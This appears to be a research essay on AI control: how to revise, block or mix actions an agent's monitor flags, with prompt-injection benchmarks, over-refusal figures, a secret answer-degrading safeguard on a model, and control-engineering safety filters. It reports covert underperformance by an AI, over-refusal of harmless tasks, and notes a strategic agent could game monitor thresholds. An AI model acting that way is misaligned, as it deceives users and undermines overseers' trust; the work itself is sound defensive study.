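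Geometric mixing works best when both models give substantial probability to the same acceptable option. Suppose the agent gives 60% to deleting the branches, 39% to listing them and 1% to asking the user. The trusted model gives 1% to deleting, 39% to listing and 60% to asking. A linear mix lists the branches 39% of the time, whatever the weights. An equal geometric mix lists them 72% of the time, because each of the other options gets only 1% from one of the models. If listing is the right choice, the geometric mix chooses correctly more often than either model alone, which a linear mix can never do.

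The mixture still deletes the branches 14% of the time. If there is a 15% chance that the deletion is harmful, this loses 21 minutes on average, compared with 1.5 minutes if the trusted model decides alone. A mixture that is good at finding compromises can still be much too likely to take an irreversible action.

For a single irreversible action, a linear mix never beats handing the whole decision to the better model, because losses are linear. A mix might still help on unflagged actions. In the running example, the two harmful actions that the monitor misses lose 2,000 minutes in total. Giving a perfectly safe trusted model 10% of the influence over unflagged actions would save about 200 of those minutes. But that model would also handle nearly 1,000 harmless actions, which would lose almost 3,000 minutes at 3 extra minutes each. This is worthwhile only if each handover adds less than about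 12 seconds.

Running both models on every action also takes a lot of computation, and mixing their probabilities word by word is awkward if they divide text into different units. Mixing the probabilities of whole commands avoids this mismatch, but each model then has to assign a probability to commands the other proposed.

### Why the average of two safe plans can be unsafe

A car is heading for an obstacle and needs to move at least 1.5 metres sideways to get past. One controller would swerve 2 metres left and another 2 metres right. Either plan works, but averaging them sends the car straight into the obstacle.

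If the left-hand plan has weight w, the car moves 4w − 2 metres to the left, with negative values meaning right. It hits the obstacle at every weight between 12.5% and 87.5%, not only when the two plans are weighted equally. A system that gradually shifts control from one controller to the other as suspicion rises would pass through this whole range, while an abrupt switch made early enough would avoid it.

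The average is safe if the safe choices form a convex set, meaning that every point between two safe points is also safe. Speeds below a limit form such a set, since the average of two legal speeds is legal. Paths around an obstacle don't, because the average of a path to its left and a path to its right can run into it.

Choosing one of the plans at random avoids the problem. The car goes left with probability w and right otherwise, and it is safe either way. A system does this when it mixes two models' probabilities over complete plans and then draws one plan. The danger returns if it draws the parts of a plan separately. Suppose that, given two copies of a file, the agent would keep copy A and delete copy B, while the trusted model would do the reverse. If the system chooses between the models with equal probability, independently for each copy, it deletes both copies a quarter of the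 time.

An agent's steps usually aren't that independent. After one deletion, a sensible model would detect that only one copy remains. But the models' actions could still conflict over many steps, for example if one starts a database migration and the other tries to restore the old format. Letting one model control each complete unit of work is safer than drawing a new controller for every command.

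Continuous mixing can be safe if the backup takes over completely when it has to. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds the two controllers' commands together, with weight μ on the backup's and 1 − μ on the main controller's. The weight μ rises as the vehicle approaches the edge of the region from which the backup can still keep it safe. At the edge, μ is 1 and the main controller has no influence, so the vehicle never leaves the region. The proof that it stays inside requires a backup with a known guarantee of safety, which nobody has for a trusted language model. Even with the guarantee, the two controllers' commands can conflict. In a simulation where the main controller accelerated towards a boundary and the backup braked, the mixture stayed safe but oscillated at the edge.

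### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Another soft response is to keep the same model but weaken its help. Anthropic planned to do this secretly for some requests when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The safeguard covered work on frontier language models, such as systems for training them across many machines and the design of specialised chips.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the passage from the original system card. Fable would answer the request itself, but Anthropic could make the answer less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting a small number of its parameters. Users would not be told. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average number of requests, around 30% of their requests would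 be affected. AI developers probably send far more than the average customer, so the share was likely lower, but it could still have been a large part of their work.

Anthropic limited this help because it thought faster AI development might be dangerous, especially at companies without comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical limit would also restrain the developers most willing to ignore those terms.

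In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it hid the limit so it could release the model sooner. People can probe a visible safeguard, the company explained, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard, it said, could be narrower, with very few false positives.

Researchers objected almost immediately, for several reasons. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is "categorically misaligned AI". He considered the visible cybersecurity and biology safeguards frustrating but consistent, and asked why AI research didn't get the same kind of classifier. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research that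 might conflict with its maker's goals.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. On this view, the limit would worsen the imbalance of power without stopping frontier progress. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the limit strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that such limits slow scientific progress, including AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

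The objection to secrecy seems the strongest. A developer who sees a fallback can retry, complain or use another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days looking for the fault in their own code. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, which makes it harder for Anthropic to check that there are very few. Everyone who does similar work has a reason to doubt the answers they receive, even if the safeguard never affects them, and the 0.03% figure doesn't include that loss of trust.

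Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card. The commentary accepts that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help rivals build frontier models, but calls the original policy a serious mistake. Anthropic said it had made the wrong trade-off and that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

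The false positives appear to have been manageable. By September, Anthropic listed frontier model development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. It hasn't published the figures needed to compare the visible classifier with the hidden one, but after three months of work, much of the practical case for secrecy seems to be gone. The restriction remains, and Opus 5.5 now has a similar one, which visibly falls back to Opus 5. Willison welcomed the notice to users but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

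## Revising the action instead of refusing it

Revision aims to change only the harmful part of a flagged action. For example, the agent could still email the report to the client, but without its confidential paragraph. Secretly weakening an answer, by contrast, makes all of it worse, including the harmless parts.

Either the agent or a second model can write the revision. The agent has the task and its earlier steps in context, so it can usually keep more of the useful work. But its context also still contains whatever led it to the harmful action, such as a planted instruction. A second model can start without that influence, but it has less information about the task and may remove things the user needed.

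Revising also has to be better than simply blocking. Suppose a revision leaves a share r of the harm and loses a share u of the usefulness. Ignoring the time it takes,

expected loss from revising = prH + (1 − p)uB

As before, H is 1,000 minutes and B is 10. A typical flagged action in the running example has a 15% probability of harm, and blocking it loses 8.5 minutes. A revision that loses a fifth of the action's usefulness is better than blocking only if it removes more than about 95% of the harm. For an action with a 1% probability of harm, the same revision needs to remove only a little over a fifth of the harm.

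A second check can make a mediocre revision good enough. If 30% of harmful actions are still harmful after the agent revises them, and the monitor catches 90% of those, only 3% get through. This assumes the monitor recognises the harm as easily after the revision as before, but the revision may have removed the signs that revealed the harm.

### How TRIAD revises a plan

The monitor that Sun and colleagues trained to ask for revisions is part of TRIAD, a framework they published in June 2026. It runs at each step of a task.

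1. The agent explains its next step in a sentence or two and proposes a tool call, which doesn't run yet.
2. The monitor, a fairly small language model, reads the user's task, the history, the proposal and the list of available tools. It writes a short analysis of what the user wanted, where the agent's reasoning went wrong, what the call would do, whether it serves the user's goal and whether earlier text contained planted instructions. It ends with one of three decisions: proceed, update or refuse.
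3. If the decision is "proceed", the call runs and the agent moves on. If it is "refuse", the agent explains why it can't help, and the task ends.
4. If it is "update", the analysis goes into the agent's temporary context, with an instruction to treat it as authoritative. The agent writes a new plan and a new call, and the monitor checks them from scratch.
5. If the monitor asks for an update three times at the same step, the task ends without running the call.

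In one test, a user asked for a review of the legal implications of a merger. The first tool returned its findings along with a planted instruction to open an unrelated client's records, and the agent proposed to do so. The monitor returned "update" and noted in its analysis that the instruction hadn't come from the user and that the records had nothing to do with the merger. The agent then proposed a compliance check instead, which the monitor allowed. In a similar test, the same underlying model without the special training also detected the planted instruction, but it returned "refuse", and the user got no review.

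The loop rarely runs for long. The monitor requested an update in 1,885 of about 12,000 rounds. One more round settled 93.4% of these cases, a second settled 4.1%, and 2.5% reached the limit. Settled cases include those the monitor eventually refused. The average step took 7.0 seconds instead of 1.9. That adds about 17 minutes to a 200-step session, because TRIAD checks every step, including the harmless ones that Claude Code and Codex exempt.

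Sun and colleagues tested four agents with malicious instructions placed either in a tool's output or in the user's request. On average, TRIAD reduced the share of successful attacks from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised the share of users' tasks the agents completed from 28.45% to 68.60%.

The second improvement came mostly from agents that were easily diverted from the user's task by attacks. GPT-5.1 already resisted most instructions planted in tool outputs. TRIAD cut the success rate of these attacks from 27% to 11%, but raised GPT-5.1's task completion rate only from 70% to 73%.

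### The price of more completed tasks

ToolSafe, the system by Mou and colleagues, usually stopped more attacks than TRIAD, but agents using it completed far fewer tasks. Its advantage in stopping attacks was largest for the open-weight model Kimi-2.5 when the malicious instruction was in the user's request.

| System | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 68.53% | 19.19% |
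| ToolSafe | 2.99% | 4.24% |
| TRIAD with ToolSafe's monitor | 13.26% | 15.51% |
| TRIAD with its own monitor, before training | 6.42% | 34.02% |
| TRIAD with its own monitor, after training | 12.01% | 51.10% |

According to Sun and colleagues, ToolSafe turns its monitor's rating into a yes-or-no verdict and gives the agent a generic hint, such as "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls". Mou and colleagues, who developed ToolSafe, write instead that it returns the monitor's analysis so that the agent can revise its plan and continue, whereas LlamaFirewall, an older system, ends the run as soon as it detects a problem. On either account, ToolSafe lets the agent try again, so this comparison is between two kinds of feedback, not between revising and blocking.

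The loop alone doesn't explain TRIAD's higher task success. With ToolSafe's monitor in the same loop, Kimi-2.5 completed only 15.5% of the tasks. Even TRIAD's monitor refused too readily before it was trained to treat hijacked tasks as repairable. Across all four agents, this training raised the task completion rate from about 26% to 69%, but it also nearly doubled the attack success rate, from 5.5% to 10.4%.

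Whether this is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a successful attack is 100 times as bad as an uncompleted task, as in the branch example. ToolSafe is then much better for tasks under attack, since 9 percentage points fewer successful attacks outweigh 47 points fewer completed tasks. But most tasks contain no attack. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, another benchmark, Kimi-2.5 scored 79 out of 100 with TRIAD and 54 with ToolSafe, compared with 91 with no monitor. A rough estimate combining the two benchmarks is that TRIAD is better if fewer than about 3% of tasks contain an attack.

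TRIAD hasn't eliminated unnecessary refusals either. The four agents refused 12% to 19% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks with TRIAD, compared with 0% to 4% without a monitor.

### Different actions that are no safer

An agent can change its action in response to feedback without becoming safer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, used a model to predict the consequences of an agent's proposed action. In one version of the experiment, the prediction was only advice, so the agent could keep or change its action. On digital office tasks, agents changed their action in about 90% of cases where they had consulted a prediction. The rate of safety improvement was between 0% and 20%, though this rate has a different denominator.

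Zhao and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which an action had to pass the check before it could run. If it failed, the agent revised it and the system checked it again, much as in TRIAD. On the office tasks, this raised the safety scores of all four agents by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion fell by 8 points for one agent and 5 for another, and changed by no more than about a point for the other two. The agents also processed about six times as much text per task. In simulated household tasks, they processed about three times as much, and the effect on safety was mixed.

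The content of the feedback may matter less for safety than one would expect. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the improvement in safety remained. The agents may have been reacting partly to the interruption itself, in which case even a retry without feedback would help somewhat. TRIAD's results suggest that the content does matter for usefulness, since agents completed far more tasks when the monitor's feedback could specify which part of the plan to keep.

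Some agents also give up too much after a warning. *AgentGuard* (2026) adds 15 learned safety rules to a coding agent. Reviewers compared its runs with those of the same agent without the rules, and found 129 in which the rules had prevented an abnormal action. In 100 of these, the agent still finished all the legitimate work. But the rules introduced abnormal behaviour in seven runs, and in 55 runs the agent failed to finish harmless work that it could have completed. *AgentGuard* concludes that the main remaining problem is getting an agent to continue safely after a rule has stopped it.

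### The same retries, with very different results

Two benchmarks use almost the same procedure and get very different results. In both, a monitor can reject an action and return its reasons, and the agent may then revise the action up to twice.

*Guardian Agent Bench*, by Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), presents GuardianAgentBench, a set of 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. Most of the team work for Vectara, a company with its own agent platform. Without a monitor, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the scenarios. With the monitor, it passed 30 of those 151 and failed only two of the 429 it had previously passed.

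*OSGuard* tests an agent on 45 ordinary desktop tasks with an added hazard. For example, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also contains other history, which the agent should leave alone. Without a monitor, the agent completed 28 tasks safely (62.2%) and 17 unsafely (37.8%). With the monitor, it still completed 28 safely, while unsafe completions fell to 15 (33.3%) and the system stopped the other two tasks. Only one unsafe run became a safe success. Of the two stopped tasks, one had been completed unsafely without the monitor and the other safely.

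The kind of mistake probably explains much of this difference. The failures in GuardianAgentBench are mostly errors in using tools, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. The monitor can often recognise these from the conversation and the list of tools, and its feedback, such as "missing required parameter", comes close to stating the fix. In OSGuard, the action looks like a normal way to do the task, and the danger depends on what else is on the computer. The monitor there judged about 80% of individual actions correctly across the whole benchmark, but only half of those in tasks with added hazards.

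Both results have limits. OSGuard's 45 tasks are too few to measure a small effect, so a difference of two tasks could easily be chance. In GuardianAgentBench, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded, though it agreed with human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the benchmark also measures reliability more than safety, since errors such as forgetting to check a calendar are rarely dangerous.

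### Rewriting by a second model

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compares the two ways to revise more directly. Verma and colleagues work for Responsible AI Labs, which sells the system they tested. They collected 4,276 answers by four language models to questions about subjects such as law, healthcare and programming. The company's evaluator scored each answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, fairness and transparency. It gave 426 answers an overall score below 7, and the researchers tried to repair each of these in three ways, with up to three attempts each.

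| Response | Answers that passed afterwards | Passed, counting only five qualities | Usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the answer and retry without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| The original model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| A second model rewrites with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The failing answers had an average usefulness of 4.70 before repair. The second model's rewrites fixed nearly all of them but cut their usefulness by 22.3%, while usefulness stayed about the same when the original model revised them. The second model also changed the original meaning more, according to an automatic measure of text similarity.

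The middle column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, on which most answers scored badly whatever the subject. On the other five qualities, feedback gave the original model an advantage of only about 7 percentage points over a blind retry. Of the 169 answers that the original model failed to repair, 21 ended up worse than before.

The 96.9% is a poor measure of safety. The same company's evaluator wrote the feedback and judged the result, and the second model was instructed to satisfy all eight of the evaluator's criteria, so the figure partly measures how well that model can write for that evaluator. Also, fewer than 1% of all the answers failed on safety, so few of the repairs involved danger.

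Verma and colleagues tested tool calls separately, in 1,600 runs for each response. With no monitor, 10.6% of the runs included an unsafe call. Checking each call before it ran reduced this to 7.7%, and letting the agent revise its plan after a block reduced it to 7.1%. The difference between the last two rates is about ten runs and could easily be chance (p = 0.61).

This is weak evidence against revision, because the agents made only 31 plan revisions in those 1,600 runs. Revision also had little lost usefulness to restore, since agents completed 70% to 71% of their tasks under every response, including a plain block. None of the 31 revisions led to a different unsafe call, but with so few cases the true rate could still be almost 10%. In system administration, the area closest to the branch deletion, 16.5% of runs were still unsafe with both the check and the revision, down from 21.5%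 with neither.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

A model can also learn to leave out the harmful part before any monitor flags it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this when it answers questions. OpenAI had trained earlier models to answer a request in full if they judged it acceptable and otherwise to refuse. Small differences in wording could change their decision. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when asked a neutral question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a more suspicious request for the same information.

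The new training, called safe-completion, judges the answer instead of the request. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is their product:

reward = h × s

Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. To use invented scores, a detailed manual might get h = 1 and s = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, also for a reward of 0.1. A general overview of common methods, with advice on protecting a car, might get h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it can without a large loss of safety. If no part of the request is acceptable, it can still earn some reward by explaining why and suggesting an alternative.

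To isolate the effect of this training, OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. Human reviewers judged their answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The safe-completion model gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers.

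Automatic grading gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts covering more subjects. Safety improved most for dual-use requests, where the user's intention is unclear. The remaining failures were also milder, with less of the specific detail that would help someone do harm. A simple failure rate doesn't capture this advantage of graded responses. A model that was already holding back details gives away much less when it misjudges a request than a model that either refuses or answers in full.

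Safe completion did slightly worse in one category, malicious requests about illicit activities. Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably minor, because unsafe answers to malicious requests had become less severe overall. That is plausible, and a few more failures could still mean less total harm if they are milder. But partial answers probably also help least when a request is plainly malicious, because hardly any of it is legitimate.

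*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, designed to keep a clear refusal and add something useful after it. The method changes a model's internal activity while the model writes, without retraining it. It first measures whether that activity resembles the pattern that usually comes before a refusal, and the model answers normally if it doesn't. If it does, the method pushes the model towards refusing at the start of the answer, then gradually reduces that push and strengthens another, towards explanations and safe alternatives. A quarter of the way to the maximum length, the push towards refusing has fallen by half and the other has grown by half.

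On harmful requests, the share of Llama-3.1's answers that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. Among those answers, the share that also contained unsafe material rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because both shares rose, the share of all harmful requests that drew an answer with both a safe alternative and unsafe material rose about sixfold, from roughly 2% to 13%. Users who would have been content with a refusal are worse off as a result.

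Starting with a refusal helped. When Kwon and colleagues removed that part of the method, leakage rose to 24.9% and the rate of safe alternatives fell to 50.0%. The other model they tested, Qwen2.5, already offered a safe alternative 84.3% of the time. With the method, that rate fell to 83.1% and leakage rose from 6.1% to 8.0%, so a model that already gives good partial answers may not benefit from the method.

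### What revision cannot fix

Revision can't help when the monitor misses a harmful action, as it does twice in the running example. OSGuard shows in practice that feedback is of little use when the monitor often fails to recognise the danger.

A monitor can also detect one problem and miss another. Suppose the email to the client contains the confidential paragraph and has a list of other customers' addresses attached. If the monitor flags only the paragraph, the agent removes it, the second check finds nothing wrong, and the addresses go out. A block would have stopped both, even though the monitor detected only one. Revision therefore requires a more complete diagnosis than blocking.

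Fixing each action doesn't make the whole task safe either. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave agents predictions already verified in a sandbox, and the agents still broke safety rules later in the task. An agent might copy a customer file into a folder in one step and change the folder's permissions in another. Each step could be acceptable on its own, but together they would let anyone read the file.

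Some actions have no harmless part to keep. If an agent drafts a message to trick a customer into revealing a password, deleting a sentence or softening the tone only makes the trick slightly less effective. Revision doesn't help when the user's goal is harmful either. In one AgentHarm task, the user asks the agent to log in to strangers' bank accounts with stolen passwords and transfer money. The first step is only to retrieve the login data, and TRIAD's monitor could in principle have narrowed or replaced that step. It was right to refuse the whole task instead, because any revision that served the user's goal would have helped the theft.

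A revision may also require information that neither the agent nor the monitor has. In the case of the old branches on the server, the monitor can point out that the deletion is too broad, but if the agent doesn't know which branches the user's colleagues still need, its second list may be no better than the first. The sensible revision is to ask the user. In the TRIAD experiments, the agents had instructions not to ask follow-up questions, so they could only guess, do something else or give up.

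## Switching and minimal correction in control engineering

Neither the agent nor the monitor can calculate the smallest change that would make the branch deletion safe, but for a robot driving towards a wall, that calculation takes one line. Control engineers, who design systems that steer aircraft, robots and spacecraft, have therefore compared full takeovers with small corrections much more precisely than anyone has for language agents.

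Control engineers start with a main controller, such as a neural network or a person, that does the task well but that nobody has proved safe. They put a safety filter between this controller and the motors, and the filter can change a command before it takes effect. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that saved a student pilot in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The filter rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

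### Two kinds of filter

Both kinds of filter keep the system inside the safe set, which contains only the states from which it can still avoid an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it is already outside the safe set because no brakes could prevent the crash.

A Simplex system does this by switching. It predicts where the main controller's next command would lead. If the result is inside the safe set, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified takes over. This is an all-or-nothing response, like a full fallback.

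A control barrier function filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. The function h measures the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If u_des is the desired command, the filter sends the command u that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The first part is the squared distance between the two commands. The second lets the margin fall no faster than a rate proportional to the margin itself. Far from the edge, almost any command satisfies this condition, so the filter changes nothing. At the edge, h is zero and the margin can't fall at all. (The filter doesn't average two controllers' commands, so it avoids the problem of the car that hits an obstacle by steering between two safe routes.)

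### A robot heading for a wall

A robot is driving toward a wall at 2 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². Let h be the distance to the wall and u the robot's speed. The distance shrinks at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α set to 1 per second, the highest speed the filter allows, in m/s, equals the distance in metres, so it starts slowing the robot 2 m from the wall.

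The switch to full braking can happen much later. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m.

| Distance to wall | Speed with switching | Speed with minimal correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 2 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 1 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

The correction is gentler, since it never needs more than half the available braking, but it slows the work. The robot takes about 1.4 seconds to get from 2 m to 0.5 m, compared with 0.75 seconds at full speed.

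The switch leaves no room for error. If the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the robot hits the wall at 1 m/s. If the brakes work but the switch comes a tenth of a second late, it hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. The filtered robot would stay safe in either case.

This is partly a matter of tuning, though. Switching at 1 m instead of 0.5 m would prevent a crash even if both faults occurred together, and the robot would still drive at full speed for longer than with the filter. The filter can also start later, at 1 m with α at 2 per second, but then it needs the full 4 m/s² of braking. If the margin accounts for the stopping distance, as in a similar example by Hobbs and colleagues, the filter can wait until almost 0.5 m. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan describe late intervention as a challenge in designing Simplex systems and note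 that engineers can tune when a barrier filter acts.

### Smoothness, interference and computation

In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues tried several filters on a simulated pendulum that has to stay upright. For the first six seconds, the desired command pushed it as hard as possible one way and then the other. A simple switching filter kept the pendulum safe but chattered, meaning it switched back and forth very rapidly, which is undesirable in a real machine. The barrier filter eliminated the chattering.

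Overall, however, the filters with the largest safe sets changed the commands least, and the barrier filter was not one of them. One that was, another switching filter, had a safe set that came from a more exhaustive calculation. Determining more precisely what was safe reduced changes to the commands more than correcting gradually did.

Wabersich and colleagues also calculated an ideal filter that was given every future command. It overrode the controller for about the first two seconds and then let every command through. It interfered far less in total than any practical filter. Making the smallest correction at each moment can therefore add up to a large correction over the task.

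Minimal correction also takes more computing than switching, but working out what is safe can take even more. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) timed four filters on the same task. The fastest was switching with a formula for the safe set. Minimal correction with a formula took 3.25 times as long. When the filter had to simulate the backup controller's path instead, switching took 11.3 times as long as the fastest filter and minimal correction took 13.3 times as long. The slower approach can still be fast enough for real machines. Llanes and colleagues ran a filter of this kind on two drones and updated the commands 100 times a second.

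### Choosing when to switch

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that all rely on a known backup manoeuvre, such as driving to a safe parking spot.

- Backup CBF is a barrier filter. It adjusts the command continuously so that the backup manoeuvre always remains possible.
- Model predictive shielding gives a yes-or-no answer. It simulates the main controller for one more short interval, followed by the backup. If that path is safe, the main controller continues, and otherwise the backup takes over.
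- Gatekeeper runs the same simulation for many possible switching times and picks the latest safe one. The main controller continues as long as any of the later switches would be safe.

In one simulation, a robot had to drive down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it, faster than the robot could drive. The only refuge was a pocket in the side wall. In a second simulation, a car had a clear lane ahead, but its backup manoeuvre was to change lanes across traffic.

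| Filter | Commands unchanged, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Commands unchanged, highway | Computing time, hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% | 1.3 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% | 10.9 ms |

With the first two filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never got past the obstacle, and the car on the highway changed lanes unnecessarily. These filters check whether the backup manoeuvre would work now or a moment from now, so they can interrupt a main controller that would have been safe without intervention. In the hallway, Gatekeeper checked up to ten seconds ahead, which showed that the robot could leave the pocket and still have a safe retreat later. Checking the switching times in parallel cut Gatekeeper's computing time to 1.3 ms.

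Gatekeeper's response is all-or-nothing, yet it interfered least often, so a well-timed switch can be less disruptive than a continuous correction. However, the comparison somewhat favours gatekeeper. The table shows how often a filter changed a command but not by how much, which penalises a filter that makes many tiny corrections. In both scenarios, the backup manoeuvre is a poor guide to whether the main plan is safe, and one of the researchers, Panagou, helped develop gatekeeper. All three filters become more restrictive if the backup manoeuvre is poor, and none is reliable if the simulation is wrong.

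### What agents learn from each filter

A filter can also affect what a controller learns. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 small neural-network controllers by trial and error for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training...* (2022). They trained ten controllers in each set-up, using different random seeds, and then had each one attempt its task 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The main task was to dock a spacecraft while obeying a speed limit that tightened as it approached the target. In some set-ups, the controller lost points whenever the filter intervened.

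These are the results for docking in two dimensions with PPO, a common training method, and a formula for the safe set:

| Filter during training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per attempt, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Minimal correction, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Switching, with penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Minimal correction, with penalty | 93% | 80% | 153 |

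Agents trained with minimal correction docked most often while they had the filter, but came to depend on it. Without a penalty, their success rate fell from 96% to 23% when the researchers turned the filter off. The switching agents seemed independent by that measure, but without a penalty they broke the limit just as freely. Only switching combined with a penalty produced agents that docked and obeyed the limit without the filter.

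Hamilton and colleagues think switching works better because it doesn't intervene until the last moment, so the agent sees more of what its own commands do. Agents did much worse when they learned from the filter's commands as if those commands were their own, and none docked in this task with either filter.

The results vary a lot by chance. Agents trained with a penalty for violations but no filter should perform the same in every batch, yet their success rate without a filter ranged from 68% to 93% across four batches. The gap between 89% and 80% in the table could therefore easily be chance. The difference between about one violation and 153 is harder to attribute to chance, but it shrank to one versus six when the agents docked in three dimensions.

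These filter-free agents were already fairly safe, breaking the limit only about once per attempt. The switching filter intervened about once per attempt, while minimal correction intervened about 135 times. Neither filter noticeably changed how often the agents docked, so frequent small corrections need not harm the task.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar pattern with a simulated drone, using five training methods and ten seeds for each. Agents did better on average, and relied less on the filter, when it replaced an unsafe command with a random safe one than when it moved the command to the nearest safe one. A penalty for interventions improved both. Removing the filter and its penalty can make the agent worse. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), where agents learned to balance a pole on a cart while sending as few commands as possible, removing them cut the average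 time between commands from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds.

These experiments suggest that a language agent trained with a monitor that quietly repairs every bad action may score well without learning to avoid those actions. The evidence is indirect, since a small docking controller learns very differently from a language model.

### Temporary and latched takeovers

A filter that takes over also needs a rule for giving control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a takeover unlatched if the main controller returns as soon as the system is safe again, and latched if the backup stays in charge until the system meets a specified release condition. If the robot stops just short of the wall after an unlatched takeover, the main controller may drive at the wall again. A latched takeover could keep the robot there until someone has checked it.

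Unlatched takeovers interrupt less work but can cause chattering. Wabersich and colleagues reduce the chattering by keeping the backup controller active for a minimum time. If that time is too short, the chattering continues, and if it is too long, the main controller rarely operates.

Dunlap and colleagues recommend using both kinds in stages. Plan A is the main controller. Plan B is an unlatched filter that corrects or replaces individual commands. If Plan B fails, or a human operator wants to investigate odd behaviour, Plan C latches the backup controller, which steers the spacecraft into an orbit where it can wait without using fuel. Plan D prevents the complete loss of the spacecraft by pointing its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth.

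Claude Code has a similar sequence. A single denial does not latch, since the agent proposes the next command itself. Three denials in a row cause a latched stop, which lasts until the user responds. The fallback in Anthropic's apps latches after one flag.

### What language agents lack

The barrier filter needs a measure of distance between actions to find the safe action closest to the proposed one. Distance is harder to define for computer commands than for speeds. "chmod 777" and "chmod 755" differ by only two characters, but the first is far riskier. Two long scripts can share almost no text and do the same thing. A useful measure would have to capture how much of the user's task a replacement preserves, which requires a judgment about meaning.

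Engineers can also ignore why the main controller gives a command. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the guarantee holds whatever the main controller does, and the pendulum stayed upright under commands chosen to break its limits. But the pendulum's controller can't falsify the measured angle, whereas an agent writes much of what its monitor reads. A robot just inside the safe set is safe, but an action just below a monitor's threshold is only less suspicious than one above it, and a strategic agent could exploit that difference.

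The largest gap is in defining the safe set. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) explain in *The Safety Filter* that even in robotics, a guarantee covers only the conditions engineers have specified, such as terrain, weather and how others nearby behave. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a company's network, where the safety of deleting a branch may depend on whether a colleague has a copy.

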